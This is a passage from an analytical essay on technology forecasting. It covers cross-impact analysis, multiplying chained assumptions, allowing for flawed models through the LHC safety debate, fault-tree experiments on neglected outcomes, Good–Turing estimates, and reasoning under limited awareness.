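A tournament can measure how badly its participants misjudged an outcome, as it did with the Olympiad, but like the audits of older forecasts, it scores only what someone wrote down. Better questions help. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters about the events that would most change their minds about AI risk, and got 75 questions from them. The list is probably better than one a few organisers would write on their own, but it is still limited to what someone thought to include.

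Scenario writers have more freedom than tournament organisers. In 2021 few organisers would have thought to ask whether chatbots would talk about their feelings, but Kokotajlo came to the idea by working through a story and considering what people would do with the technology. However, he worked through only one story, and a reader can't tell whether he rejected the alternatives or never imagined them.

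Tournaments and scenarios can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The claim that China would centralise its laboratories by mid-2026 could easily have become a tournament question, with a deadline and a probability from people who had not written the scenario. Organisers could take dozens of such questions from any detailed scenario, but they would still depend on its author for the ideas, and would need several authors to get a range of ideas wide enough to be worth testing.

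## Cross-impact analysis and the attempt to forecast interactions

A forecasting tournament can produce good probabilities for fifty separate events without showing how likely any of them are to happen together. Cross-impact analysis is an attempt to estimate those joint chances. Experts judge how each event on a list would change the chances of the others if it happened, and a computer works out what their judgements imply. Theodore Gordon and his colleague Hayward published the method in 1968 to correct a flaw in Delphi, whose panels judged events separately.

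Cross-impact analysis began as a game. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that he and Olaf Helmer, his co-author on the 1964 RAND study, designed it for Kaiser Aluminum in the mid-1960s. The company gave away thousands of copies. Each card described a future event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see which other events had become more or less likely. They could also "invest" in an event they wanted, as a government might pay for research.

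### How the method works

The computer version follows the same logic:

1. Analysts list the events, usually between 10 and 40, after reading the literature and interviewing experts.
2. Experts give each event an initial probability of happening by a certain year.
3. For each event, they judge what the new probability of every other event would be if it happened. Their answers fill a table, the cross-impact matrix.
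4. The computer picks an event at random, uses a random number to decide whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the rest. It continues until it has decided every event, then starts again, often a thousand times or more.
5. The share of these runs in which an event happened is its revised probability.

An analyst can then change one number, to represent a new policy for example, and run the simulation again.

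In the 1968 version, an event with probability $P$ moved to

$$P' = P + k\,S\,f\,P(1-P)$$

where $k$ is $+1$ if the other event helps and $-1$ if it hinders, $S$ is the strength of the effect from 0 to 1, and $f$ is the fraction of the forecast period still left. Even the strongest possible help could raise a 20% event only to 36%. Selwyn Enzer, who developed a later version, objected to this ceiling. He was right to, because some interactions make an improbable thing practical within a few years, as the light hydrogen bomb did for the intercontinental missile.

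Later versions multiply the odds, $P/(1-P)$, instead. An event with a 20% probability has odds of 0.25. If another event multiplies those odds by 20, they become 5, which is a probability of 83%.

### An invented example

Suppose a forecaster is considering three events, all by the same year. The events and numbers are invented:

- A: cheap autonomous drones are widely available (50%).
- B: software can find flaws in other software automatically (60%).
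- C: the power grid depends on remotely managed equipment (40%).

Anyone responsible for protecting the grid would want to know the chance of all three. If they are independent, it is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.12$$

But advances in AI would help with both drones and software, so the forecaster might put B at 80% if A happens. Grid companies might also manage more equipment remotely once they had drones to inspect it and software to check its code, so C might be 70% if both A and B happen. The joint probability is then

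$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.28$$

The three separate probabilities have not changed. B is still 60% likely overall if its probability falls to 40% when A does not happen, and C is still 40% likely overall if its probability averages 20% across the cases where A and B do not both happen. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the probability of each event but differ by more than a factor of two on the chance that all three happen. With these separate probabilities, that chance could be anything from zero to 40%.

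The example also shows a fault in the 1968 version, which did not adjust the other probabilities when an event failed to happen. B's probability would be 80% with A and 60% without it, an average of 70%, although the forecaster had learned nothing new about B. If the original 60% already allowed for help from A, the method counted that help twice. Later versions correct this by also adjusting the probabilities when an event does not happen.

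### The burden of judging pairs

The matrix has no cell for the 70% in the example, because that figure depends on two events at once. An expert can enter only the chance of C given A and the chance of C given B. If C has a 20% chance whenever A and B do not both happen, those chances are 60% and 53%. With a full matrix of such pairwise chances, the odds method puts the chance of all three events at just under 28%, which is almost exactly right.

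Pairwise probabilities can miss interactions among three events. Suppose two manufacturers each choose connector X or Y with equal probability and without consulting each other. Their products will be compatible only if they choose the same one. Learning that the first company chose X leaves the chance of compatibility at 50%, and the same is true for every other pair of events, so every entry in the matrix stays at 50%. The simulation would give a 12.5% chance that both companies choose X and their products are compatible. The true chance is 25%, because the products are certain to be compatible if both companies choose X.

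Collecting judgements about triples would solve this problem, but the number of questions grows quickly:

| Events | Pairs | Triples | Judgements in the matrix | Joint outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 90 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | 1,560 | about 1.1 trillion |

A joint outcome specifies whether each event happens, so $n$ events have $2^n$ joint outcomes. The matrix needs two judgements for each pair of events, one for the effect of A on B and one for the effect of B on A.

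Judging even pairs of events is laborious. Gordon writes that with a 40-event matrix "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". He accepts that important interactions may involve three or more events, but thinks asking about them would make the task far more complicated. Murray Turoff, who devised another version of the method in 1972, acknowledged that he was in effect hoping such interactions were small.

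Alternatively, a forecaster can ask only about the links that seem to matter. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* describes influence diagrams, in which a forecaster draws arrows from each factor to the ones it directly affects. If no event in a list of ten has more than two direct causes, the forecaster needs at most 35 probabilities to describe all 1,024 joint outcomes. These probabilities can include effects that need two causes together, as in the connector example. But the forecaster has to choose which arrows to draw, so the diagram will omit any interaction that nobody suspects.

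AI could also do the tedious work of filling in the matrix. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses a variant called cross-impact balances. Each factor has several possible states, and the matrix contains scores for how far each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of another. A program repeatedly moves every factor to its highest-scoring state until the pattern stops changing or repeats in a cycle. The 2026 version also allows for uncertain judgements and sudden shocks. Simulated experts make a large matrix easier to fill in, but the scores still cover only pairs of factors. The scores also have to be good judgements, and AI forecasting programs have recently been weaker on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

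### Causes and conditional probabilities

Experts can understand the question "if A happens, what is the new probability of B?" in two ways. They may think about what A would cause, or about what the news of A would tell them. The second is a conditional probability in the ordinary sense and has to obey the rule

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$$

because both sides are the probability that A and B both happen. In the invented example, once the forecaster has put B at 80% given A, the chance of A given B must be 67%. In a strictly consistent matrix, half the judgements therefore follow from the other half.

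Judgements about causes needn't obey this rule. Gordon works through an example about the chemical industry in which a sixfold growth in the use of plastics has a 15% chance and more government intervention in innovation has a 20% chance. If plastics grow, the chance of intervention rises to 30%, since the public will demand protection from pollution. If the government intervenes, the chance that plastics grow falls to 10%. Both are sensible claims about causes, but they contradict each other as conditional probabilities, because the first implies a 4.5% chance that both events happen and the second implies 2%.

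Gordon does give a test for consistency. For events $n$ and $m$, the conditional probability must satisfy

$$\frac{P(n) + P(m) - 1}{P(m)} \le P(n \mid m) \le \frac{P(n)}{P(m)}$$

If $n$ has a 50% chance and $m$ a 60% chance, for instance, the probability of $n$ given $m$ has to be between 17% and 83%. When an answer falls outside the limits, the experts must revise at least one of their estimates, and Gordon counts what they learn by doing so among the method's main benefits. But both plastics judgements pass the test, because it checks one entry at a time and can't detect a contradiction between two.

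The random order of the simulation causes a further problem. Gordon tests what would happen if government intervention were certain:

| Event | Initial | Judged, if government intervenes | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of plastics grows sixfold | 15% | 10% | 13% |
| Computers do much chemical research | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Chemical industry expands into textiles | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| Returns on conventional research decline | 20% | 40% | 29% |

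Every simulated figure is about halfway between the other two, probably because in half the runs the computer calculates the other event's outcome first, so the intervention can't affect it. An official using these results to judge a new law would see roughly half the effect the experts had described. The computer could avoid this by calculating the intervention's outcome first, and Gordon and Hayward's 1968 program did process some necessary earlier events first.

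### The Minuteman test and later evidence

Gordon and Hayward tried the method on a decision the United States had already made, to deploy the Minuteman missile. Minuteman, a solid-fuelled successor to Atlas, had been on alert since 1962. They listed the events relevant to the decision, estimated their probabilities and effects on one another, and ran the simulation a thousand times. They also applied the method to the future of transport, where fast underground trains gained more from the interactions than any other kind of travel.

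The Minuteman trial showed that the procedure could run on a real problem, but it was a poor test of accuracy because Gordon and Hayward made all the estimates themselves and already knew the outcome. When they ranked events by their revised probabilities, the sequence seemed plausible to them, but they recognised that other sequences were just as consistent. A thousand runs reduce the random error to less than two percentage points for most purposes, but they do not correct the judgements used as inputs.

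A fair test would need experts who did not know the outcomes. They would give separate probabilities and fill in the matrix, and the organisers would later check whether the revised probabilities were more accurate than the original ones. The organisers would also compare the method's joint probabilities with those from assuming independence, since the method ought to improve joint probabilities most.

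Nobody seems to have published such a test. In 1994 Gordon called the assumption that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones "unproved". *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries, found theoretical arguments that the method improves accuracy but no empirical studies. It also warns that an analysis can take several months, but still recommends that companies use the method before especially important decisions, such as whether to release a new model. Using it to make people discuss interactions may be reasonable, but there is little basis for relying on the numbers.

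The evidence is better for interactions that researchers measure than for those that experts judge. For example, citation links improved Pichler, Lafond and Farmer's forecasts of patenting. But no such record exists for most events in a cross-impact matrix.

### Multiplying a long list of assumptions

A forecaster who knows that events interact can still go wrong by multiplying probabilities too readily. The multiplication itself is often a useful check. Suppose a prediction needs ten assumptions to hold, each with a 90% chance. Every step sounds safe, so the whole argument is persuasive, but if the assumptions are independent, all ten hold with probability

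$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

People also use this arithmetic to dismiss a prediction, by multiplying the individual probabilities of everything that would have to go right. The answer will be too low if the steps make one another more likely, as the steps towards the Hugging Face breach did. If the first of ten steps has a 90% chance, and each later one has a 98% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all ten is 75%.

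The answer will also be too low if the outcome can come about in other ways, because the ten assumptions describe only one route. If a second, independent route is just as likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%, and with a third such route it is 72%. Multiplying the chances of each step towards the home newspaper printer that RAND's 1964 panel expected would rightly have given the printer a low probability, but the panel would have learned little from this about whether people would read the news on a screen.

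Vannevar Bush's doubts about the long-range missile had both problems. He thought it would need an enormous rocket and precise guidance. A critic could have given each a small probability and multiplied them to get the chance of building such a missile, but the hydrogen bomb eased both requirements at once, so the Air Force turned out not to need a missile that met them.

The result also depends on how finely someone divides the steps. A critic who splits each of the original ten steps in two has to give each half a probability of about 95% to leave the total unchanged, but can easily keep writing 90%, which lowers the total to 12%. An enthusiast can raise the estimate by listing many routes, since ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. But routes that share an obstacle are not independent and may all fail together.

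A forecaster can reduce these errors by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and then estimating the probability of the outcome directly. If the direct estimate is 60% and multiplying the steps gives 10%, at least one is wrong. The forecaster may have left out another route to the outcome, treated linked steps as independent, or found the story too convincing.

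### Events missing from the matrix

Cross-impact analysis is most useful when people know all the parts of a combination but have not thought about them together. The National Academies gives several business examples. Early forecasts for personal computers and mobile phones were too low because forecasters did not imagine how falling prices would combine with network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. Xerox did pioneering work on graphical interfaces, but its managers never saw how these could combine with personal computers to change its document business. A cross-impact matrix that included both technologies would at least have made someone consider how they might interact.

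Cross-impact analysis cannot account for an influence that nobody listed. Gordon warns that any influence left out "will be completely excluded from the study". A panel assessing CFCs as refrigerants in the 1930s could have listed the price of electricity, the size of kitchens and the safety of rival gases, but no number of runs would have produced damage to the ozone layer unless someone had also thought to list it. With ten events, the simulation can find unexpected combinations among 1,024 joint outcomes, but those outcomes include only the ten listed events.

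Analysts sometimes think of a new event while filling in the matrix, and they can add it. But an eleventh event requires 20 more judgements, so they have a strong reason to keep the list short. Enzer, for example, kept only the events his experts rated most important. An event whose importance depends on a combination nobody has noticed would get a low rating and be dropped before anyone asked about its interactions.

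The analysts could add an entry for "something not on this list" and give it a probability, but they would then have to fill in its row. An expert can guess how cheap drones would change the chances of the other events, but nobody can say how an unspecified event would, because it might make any of them more or less likely.

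## Wrong models and missing outcomes

A cross-impact matrix can mislead even when every judgement in it is careful, because the method may not suit the problem or the list of events may leave out one that matters. All forecasts share both weaknesses. Forecasters can roughly correct for a wrong model, as three Oxford researchers showed in 2008 using the example of a particle collider. Missing outcomes are harder to correct for, and experiments since the 1970s show that people tend to give them too little probability.

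### The safety of the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, accelerates protons almost to the speed of light and makes them collide. Before it started, some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth. The collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the planet, or a clump of "strange matter" that turned ordinary matter into more of itself. They might also shift space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and probably leave nothing alive.

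Physicists replied that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them, and many have more energy than any collider can produce.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. They argued that the reader should not simply adopt that figure, because it holds only if the report's argument is sound. If $X$ means that the disaster happens and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

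$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

where $\neg A$ means that the argument is flawed. The report supplies only $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose the argument looks solid and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that even then the disaster has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The total is

$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

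or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a more precise calculation within the same argument would make no difference. If the report had called the disaster impossible, the answer would still be one in a million.

### How often careful arguments fail

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw may be generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, though physicists may make fewer of them. An argument can go wrong in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculations:

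- Theory. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also produces heat.
- Model. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to release 4 to 8 megatons. It released 15, because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium.
- Calculation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

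The physicists who studied collider risks had missed a flaw too. One safety argument for an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that bound.

That machine had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument from cosmic rays. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because even if such disasters were common, everyone alive would be on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the experts' conclusion held even though their argument for it was flawed.

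Researchers can reduce the chance of failure by finding several arguments for the same conclusion. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes produced at the LHC would not endanger the Earth. First, any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. Second, one that did not evaporate would be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which seems impossible under current physics. Third, if one did survive and quickly lose its charge, either it would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

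The three stages may share an assumption, and if it is false, all three could be wrong together. If each stage had an independent 1-in-100 chance of being wrong, that would happen only once in a million times. Similarly, in 1975 a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ at a conference in Oxford. It is hard to see how any argument could justify acting on such a number, because the argument itself might be flawed. If the chance of a flaw were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster in that case were also one in a trillion, the resulting risk would be $10^{-24}$, which is ten thousand trillion times larger than $10^{-40}$. People can still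 trust some tiny probabilities, such as the odds on a lottery ticket, where the calculation is short and the organisers test it with every draw.

Ord and colleagues also concluded that the LHC needed more analysis before it started. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

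This part of their case is less convincing. A flaw in a safety argument leaves the danger itself unchanged and only returns readers to what they would have believed without the argument. Each of the feared disasters requires several unconfirmed pieces of physics to be true at once, and 0.15% seems high for that combination. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a safe run would be almost certain whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

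Ord and colleagues argue that the same reasoning does not forbid people to drop a pencil, even though no proof that pencils are safe is perfect. They say that nobody knows of any way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than holding on to it, and the two risks cancel out.

### Correcting a 20-year forecast

Ord and colleagues intended their correction for tiny probabilities with enormous stakes. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the correction would barely change a forecast of 10%. But long-range technology forecasts fail far more often than 1 time in 1,000, so the correction matters for ordinary probabilities too.

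Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 2% chance that small nuclear reactors will supply a tenth of a country's electricity in 20 years. The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is wrong. In that case the best guide might be how often comparable technologies have grown that fast, say 20% of the time. The corrected forecast is

$$0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.074$$

or 7.4%. Now suppose the same model gives a 95% chance that gas will still be the country's largest source of power, and the forecaster would put this at 40% if the model is wrong. The corrected figure is lower than the original:

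$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.785$$

The result is a weighted average, so it always lies between the model's answer and the answer the forecaster would give without the model. Allowing for a wrong model can therefore raise or lower the probability of an event. Unknown unknowns should reduce people's confidence in a forecast that a disaster is nearly certain, although people often mention them only to raise the probability of one.

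The obvious objection is that the extra numbers are guesses. Nobody can measure the chance that a particular model is wrong, and still less what would happen if it were. The answer also depends heavily on them, as the 2% forecast shows:

| Chance the model is wrong | Event has a 5% chance if so | 20% chance if so | 40% chance if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 2.9% | 7.4% | 13.4% |
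| 50% | 3.5% | 11.0% | 21.0% |

The objection is right that 7.4% is too precise. No forecaster could know the probability that exactly, and "probably between 3% and 15%" would be more honest. But a forecaster who leaves out the correction is also guessing, either that the model can't be wrong or that the event is equally likely if it is. Every figure in the table is above 2%, so these guesses make the direction of the correction clear, but not its size.

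Some evidence can also replace the guesses. In *Facts vs. Fears*, a review of how people judge risk, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe experiments in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer should have fallen outside the range about 2% of the time, but it fell outside 20% to 50% of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges contained it. These results concern people's judgements rather than formal models, but they make a 30% chance of failure look reasonable.

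When forecasters have a track record, readers may not need to estimate the two numbers separately. Kahn and Wiener's main list for the year 2000, for example, proved right far less often than they had expected. A reader could give less weight to similar claims by the same writers without knowing why they were overconfident. EIA could have adjusted its gas forecasts in the same way after its 2002 review. A forecaster can always reply that the new model is better than the old one, and sometimes this is true.

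Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument may contain a mistake. In the example of the report, even someone who thought their method was 90% likely to be wrong would arrive at a probability of about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

All of these calculations need an event that someone can assign a probability to. The formula can correct a forecast that gives small reactors too low a probability, but it can't add an energy source the forecaster has never thought of.

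### The car that would not start

Forecasters usually leave room for such outcomes by ending the list with a residual category, such as "anything else". In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people use this kind of category. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use them to estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear reactors and other complex systems, and critics worried that the diagrams left out important causes.

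The three psychologists chose a simpler failure, a car that will not start. One group of college students saw a tree with six main branches, each divided into specific causes, and a seventh entry called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the branches removed. The psychologists warned everyone that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each category, counting only failures that delayed the driver by at least a minute.

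A student who noticed the gaps in a shortened tree should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The table gives the average percentages from Slovic and colleagues:

| Category | Full tree (93 students) | No starting, ignition or mischief branch (29) | No battery, fuel or engine branch (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
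| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Expected for "all other problems" | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

With the starting, ignition and mischief branches gone, the share given to "all other problems" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. The students gave most of the missing share to the remaining branches, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought cars were less likely to fail to start.

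The psychologists repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and gave 6% to "all other problems". Another 16 saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. They should have given "all other problems" 44.1%, but gave it 21.5%.

Slovic and colleagues judged the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved only 16%. But there were few mechanics, and even they overlooked more than half of what was missing from the tree, though they repaired such machines for a living.

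The experiment showed that people's estimates depended heavily on what someone else had chosen to include in the tree. It compared those estimates with other people's, not with garage records, so it can't show whether 7.8% was a good estimate for the full tree.

### Why people overlook what is not listed

Slovic and colleagues explained the result as "out of sight, out of mind". People judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and one missing from the diagram comes to mind less easily. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation alongside two others. One was ambiguity, meaning that people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and put it under a visible one. The other was credibility, meaning that people may reasonably assume that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes. If credibility were the whole explanation,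 the students would have made a sensible inference from a misleading diagram.

Experiments on doctors suggest that it is not. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above", which they put at 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Their probabilities for those three and "none of the above" added up to 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

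Forgetting could explain this result, because the longer list may have reminded doctors of appendicitis. It can't explain another of their experiments, with 52 doctors in Tel Aviv. The researchers described a man who had had a heart attack and asked each doctor for the probability of one outcome:

- dying in hospital: 14%
- leaving hospital but dying within a year: 26%
- living between one and ten years: 55%
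- living more than ten years: 69%

The patient must have exactly one of these outcomes, but the average answers add up to 164%. The doctors knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had no reason to think the researchers had singled out a likely one. They also could not have forgotten that people die at different times. Naming one period seems to have drawn their attention away from the others. When medical students judged only survival or death in hospital, the two averages added up to 99%, so the error appeared when the alternative covered several unnamed possibilities.

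The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had proposed a general explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Dividing the description of an event into more specific parts usually makes the event seem more likely, and dividing the description of the alternative usually makes the event seem less likely.

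Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors break up broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. Before technology forecasters give "anything else" a probability, they can likewise ask several people to divide it into parts, such as a rival technology, a new use, a political ban and an unexpected side effect.

Dividing up a category helps with outcomes that someone can think of. In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it themselves. A panel in the 1930s would not have discovered the link between CFCs and the ozone layer this way.

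### The Good–Turing estimate

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance of something that nobody has yet seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If a person has made $N$ observations, and $N_1$ kinds of thing have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of a completely new kind is roughly

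$$\frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose a garage keeps a log of 50 cars that would not start. Twenty had a flat battery, 12 a broken starter, 8 a fuel problem and 5 an ignition fault. Each of the remaining 5 had a cause that appears only once in the log. The estimate is 5/50, so there is about a 10% chance that the next car will have a fault that is not in the log.

Removing each car from the log in turn shows why this works. For exactly 5 of the 50 cars, the fault would not appear among the other 49. If the next car comes from the same population, it should have about a 1 in 10 chance of bringing a new fault, so the garage can estimate the probability of its residual category without naming the faults in it.

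The method assumes that the population stays the same and that each observation is independent of the last. If the garage's customers switch to electric cars, fuel and spark plugs stop mattering and software faults become more common, so the old log is a poor guide to the next surprise. Long-range technology forecasters face this problem all the time, and they can't solve it by collecting more history, because the world has changed even more since the older observations were made.

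They also have to decide what counts as a new kind. Suppose a historian lists 20 great technological surprises. If each counts as its own kind, every kind has appeared once, and the estimated chance that the next surprise will be a new kind is 20/20, or 100%. If the historian sorts them into the Hoover framework's six categories, with at least two in each, no kind has appeared exactly once and the estimate is zero. Each estimate is reasonable for its definition of a kind, since the next surprise will differ in detail from all the earlier ones but may well fit a broad category. Neither shows how large the next surprise will be or when it will come.

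Good–Turing estimates are more useful over short periods in which little changes. An AI company could sort the failures from thousands of test runs of one model by type and estimate the probability that the next failure will be of a new type. It could not safely apply that estimate to a more capable model, or to agents that had found a way to exchange messages.

### Popper on predicting knowledge

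The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more basic reason why long-range forecasts leave things out. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued in outline:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

He defended the claim about knowledge by pointing out that nobody can know today what people will first learn tomorrow. Anyone who had predicted the full design of Teller and Ulam's hydrogen bomb in 1949, two years early, would already have had the design, so they would have discovered it in 1949 rather than predicted it.

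The argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but forecasters often need to predict only what the discovery will achieve, and they can sometimes do that without knowing its content. Von Neumann and Teller, for instance, could forecast the rough weight and power of a light hydrogen bomb a year before anyone had tested one. Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts are an even better example. Solar panels became cheaper partly through many engineering improvements that nobody could have described decades earlier, yet their cost still followed a fairly regular trend.

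Popper would have answered, as he argued in the same book, that a trend is not a law and can stop at any time. He was right, so a trend cannot make a forecast certain, but it can still support useful probabilities. He also accepted that some predictions about society are possible, such as an economist's prediction of what would follow under stated conditions.

New scientific knowledge also mattered less in some of the historical cases than Popper's argument suggests. Forecasters of shale gas and small drones mainly misjudged how people would combine existing technologies and how much they would use them. The argument applies best to cases like CFCs, where the missing outcome depended on a scientific discovery.

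### Reasoning about possibilities still to be discovered

Forecasters can often tell that they are likely to discover something, even if they can't say what. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, examine how a person should reason in this position, which they call limited awareness. By their definition, someone is aware of a possibility if they could take it into account in a decision without gathering more evidence or thinking further. Limited awareness therefore covers both a concept that no scientist has yet formed and a familiar risk that has slipped someone's mind.

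They illustrate it with a simplified version of a real decision from Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and can either keep pulling it up by hand or release a moth that may eat it. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. It does not occur to her that the moth might also eat native plants and become a pest itself, or that a targeted chemical might work better than either option. The real moth destroyed the cactus and caused no such trouble, but some later Australian attempts to control pests with imported species went badly.

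A modern conservationist knows that releasing an imported species is more likely to bring surprises than pulling up plants by hand, even though she still can't list every way the release could go wrong. Steele and Stefánsson make a similar point about reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. Even supporters of that plan admit that current science can't predict all the effects of doing it globally.

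Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can include such expectations in ordinary reasoning about probability. They defend a principle called Awareness Reflection, which extends an older rule that a person's probabilities today should match the average of the ones they expect to have later. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that researchers will discover a serious and so far unimagined side effect of reflecting sunlight. If they do, she expects to think it 60% likely that the plan would do more harm than good. If they don't, she expects to put this at 10%. Her probability today should be

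$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.25$$

She has allowed for the side effect without being able to describe it. The calculation has the same form as the one for the LHC, with a new discovery in place of a flawed argument. Critics could equally object that its numbers are guesses, but she can at least base them on how often earlier interventions of similar size and novelty brought surprises.

Expecting a surprise doesn't have to change any probability. If the adviser thought researchers were as likely to find an unimagined benefit as an unimagined harm of about the same size, the two would roughly cancel out. She would still have a reason to start with a small trial that she could stop, because she expects to know more later.

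Once someone discovers a new possibility, they have to revise their old probabilities. One simple proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the old probabilities the same. If a forecaster thought one outcome three times as likely as another, it should stay three times as likely after a third is added. Steele and Stefánsson argue against this simple version in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* and discuss whether any rule of this kind can hold in general.

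Interacting technologies give a good reason to agree with them. A military planner in 1950 who has never heard of the hydrogen bomb might think the first American missile able to reach the Soviet Union is three times as likely to be winged as ballistic. Suppose he then learns that a light and very powerful bomb may be possible. Under the simple rule he would keep those odds. But such a bomb would help the ballistic missile most, because the rocket could be smaller and its poor accuracy would matter less. He should therefore shift his odds toward the ballistic missile, even though he has learned nothing new about rockets.

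## What the cases share and where they differ

Anyone who heard in 1950 that a light hydrogen bomb was possible could have worked out which missile it would favour, because the bomb removed two obstacles to that missile. The technologies in the later cases interacted differently, so forecasters would have had to look for different signs.

| Case | Forecast | Interaction | Who foresaw it | Kind of surprise | What stayed predictable |
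|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | None for "a very long period" (Bush, 1945) | Hydrogen bomb eased the limits on weight and accuracy | A military committee in outline, 1945; von Neumann and Teller with numbers, 1953 | Misjudged | Rough date |
| Shale gas | Growing US gas imports (EIA, 2003–06) | Horizontal drilling and fracturing | Drilling companies, for their own wells | Misjudged | Electricity prices |
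| Data centres | 23 GW of peak growth in five years (utilities, 2022) | AI raised demand for power | Huber and Mills in 1999, but far too early | Misjudged; final size unknown | Office equipment's power use, five years ahead |
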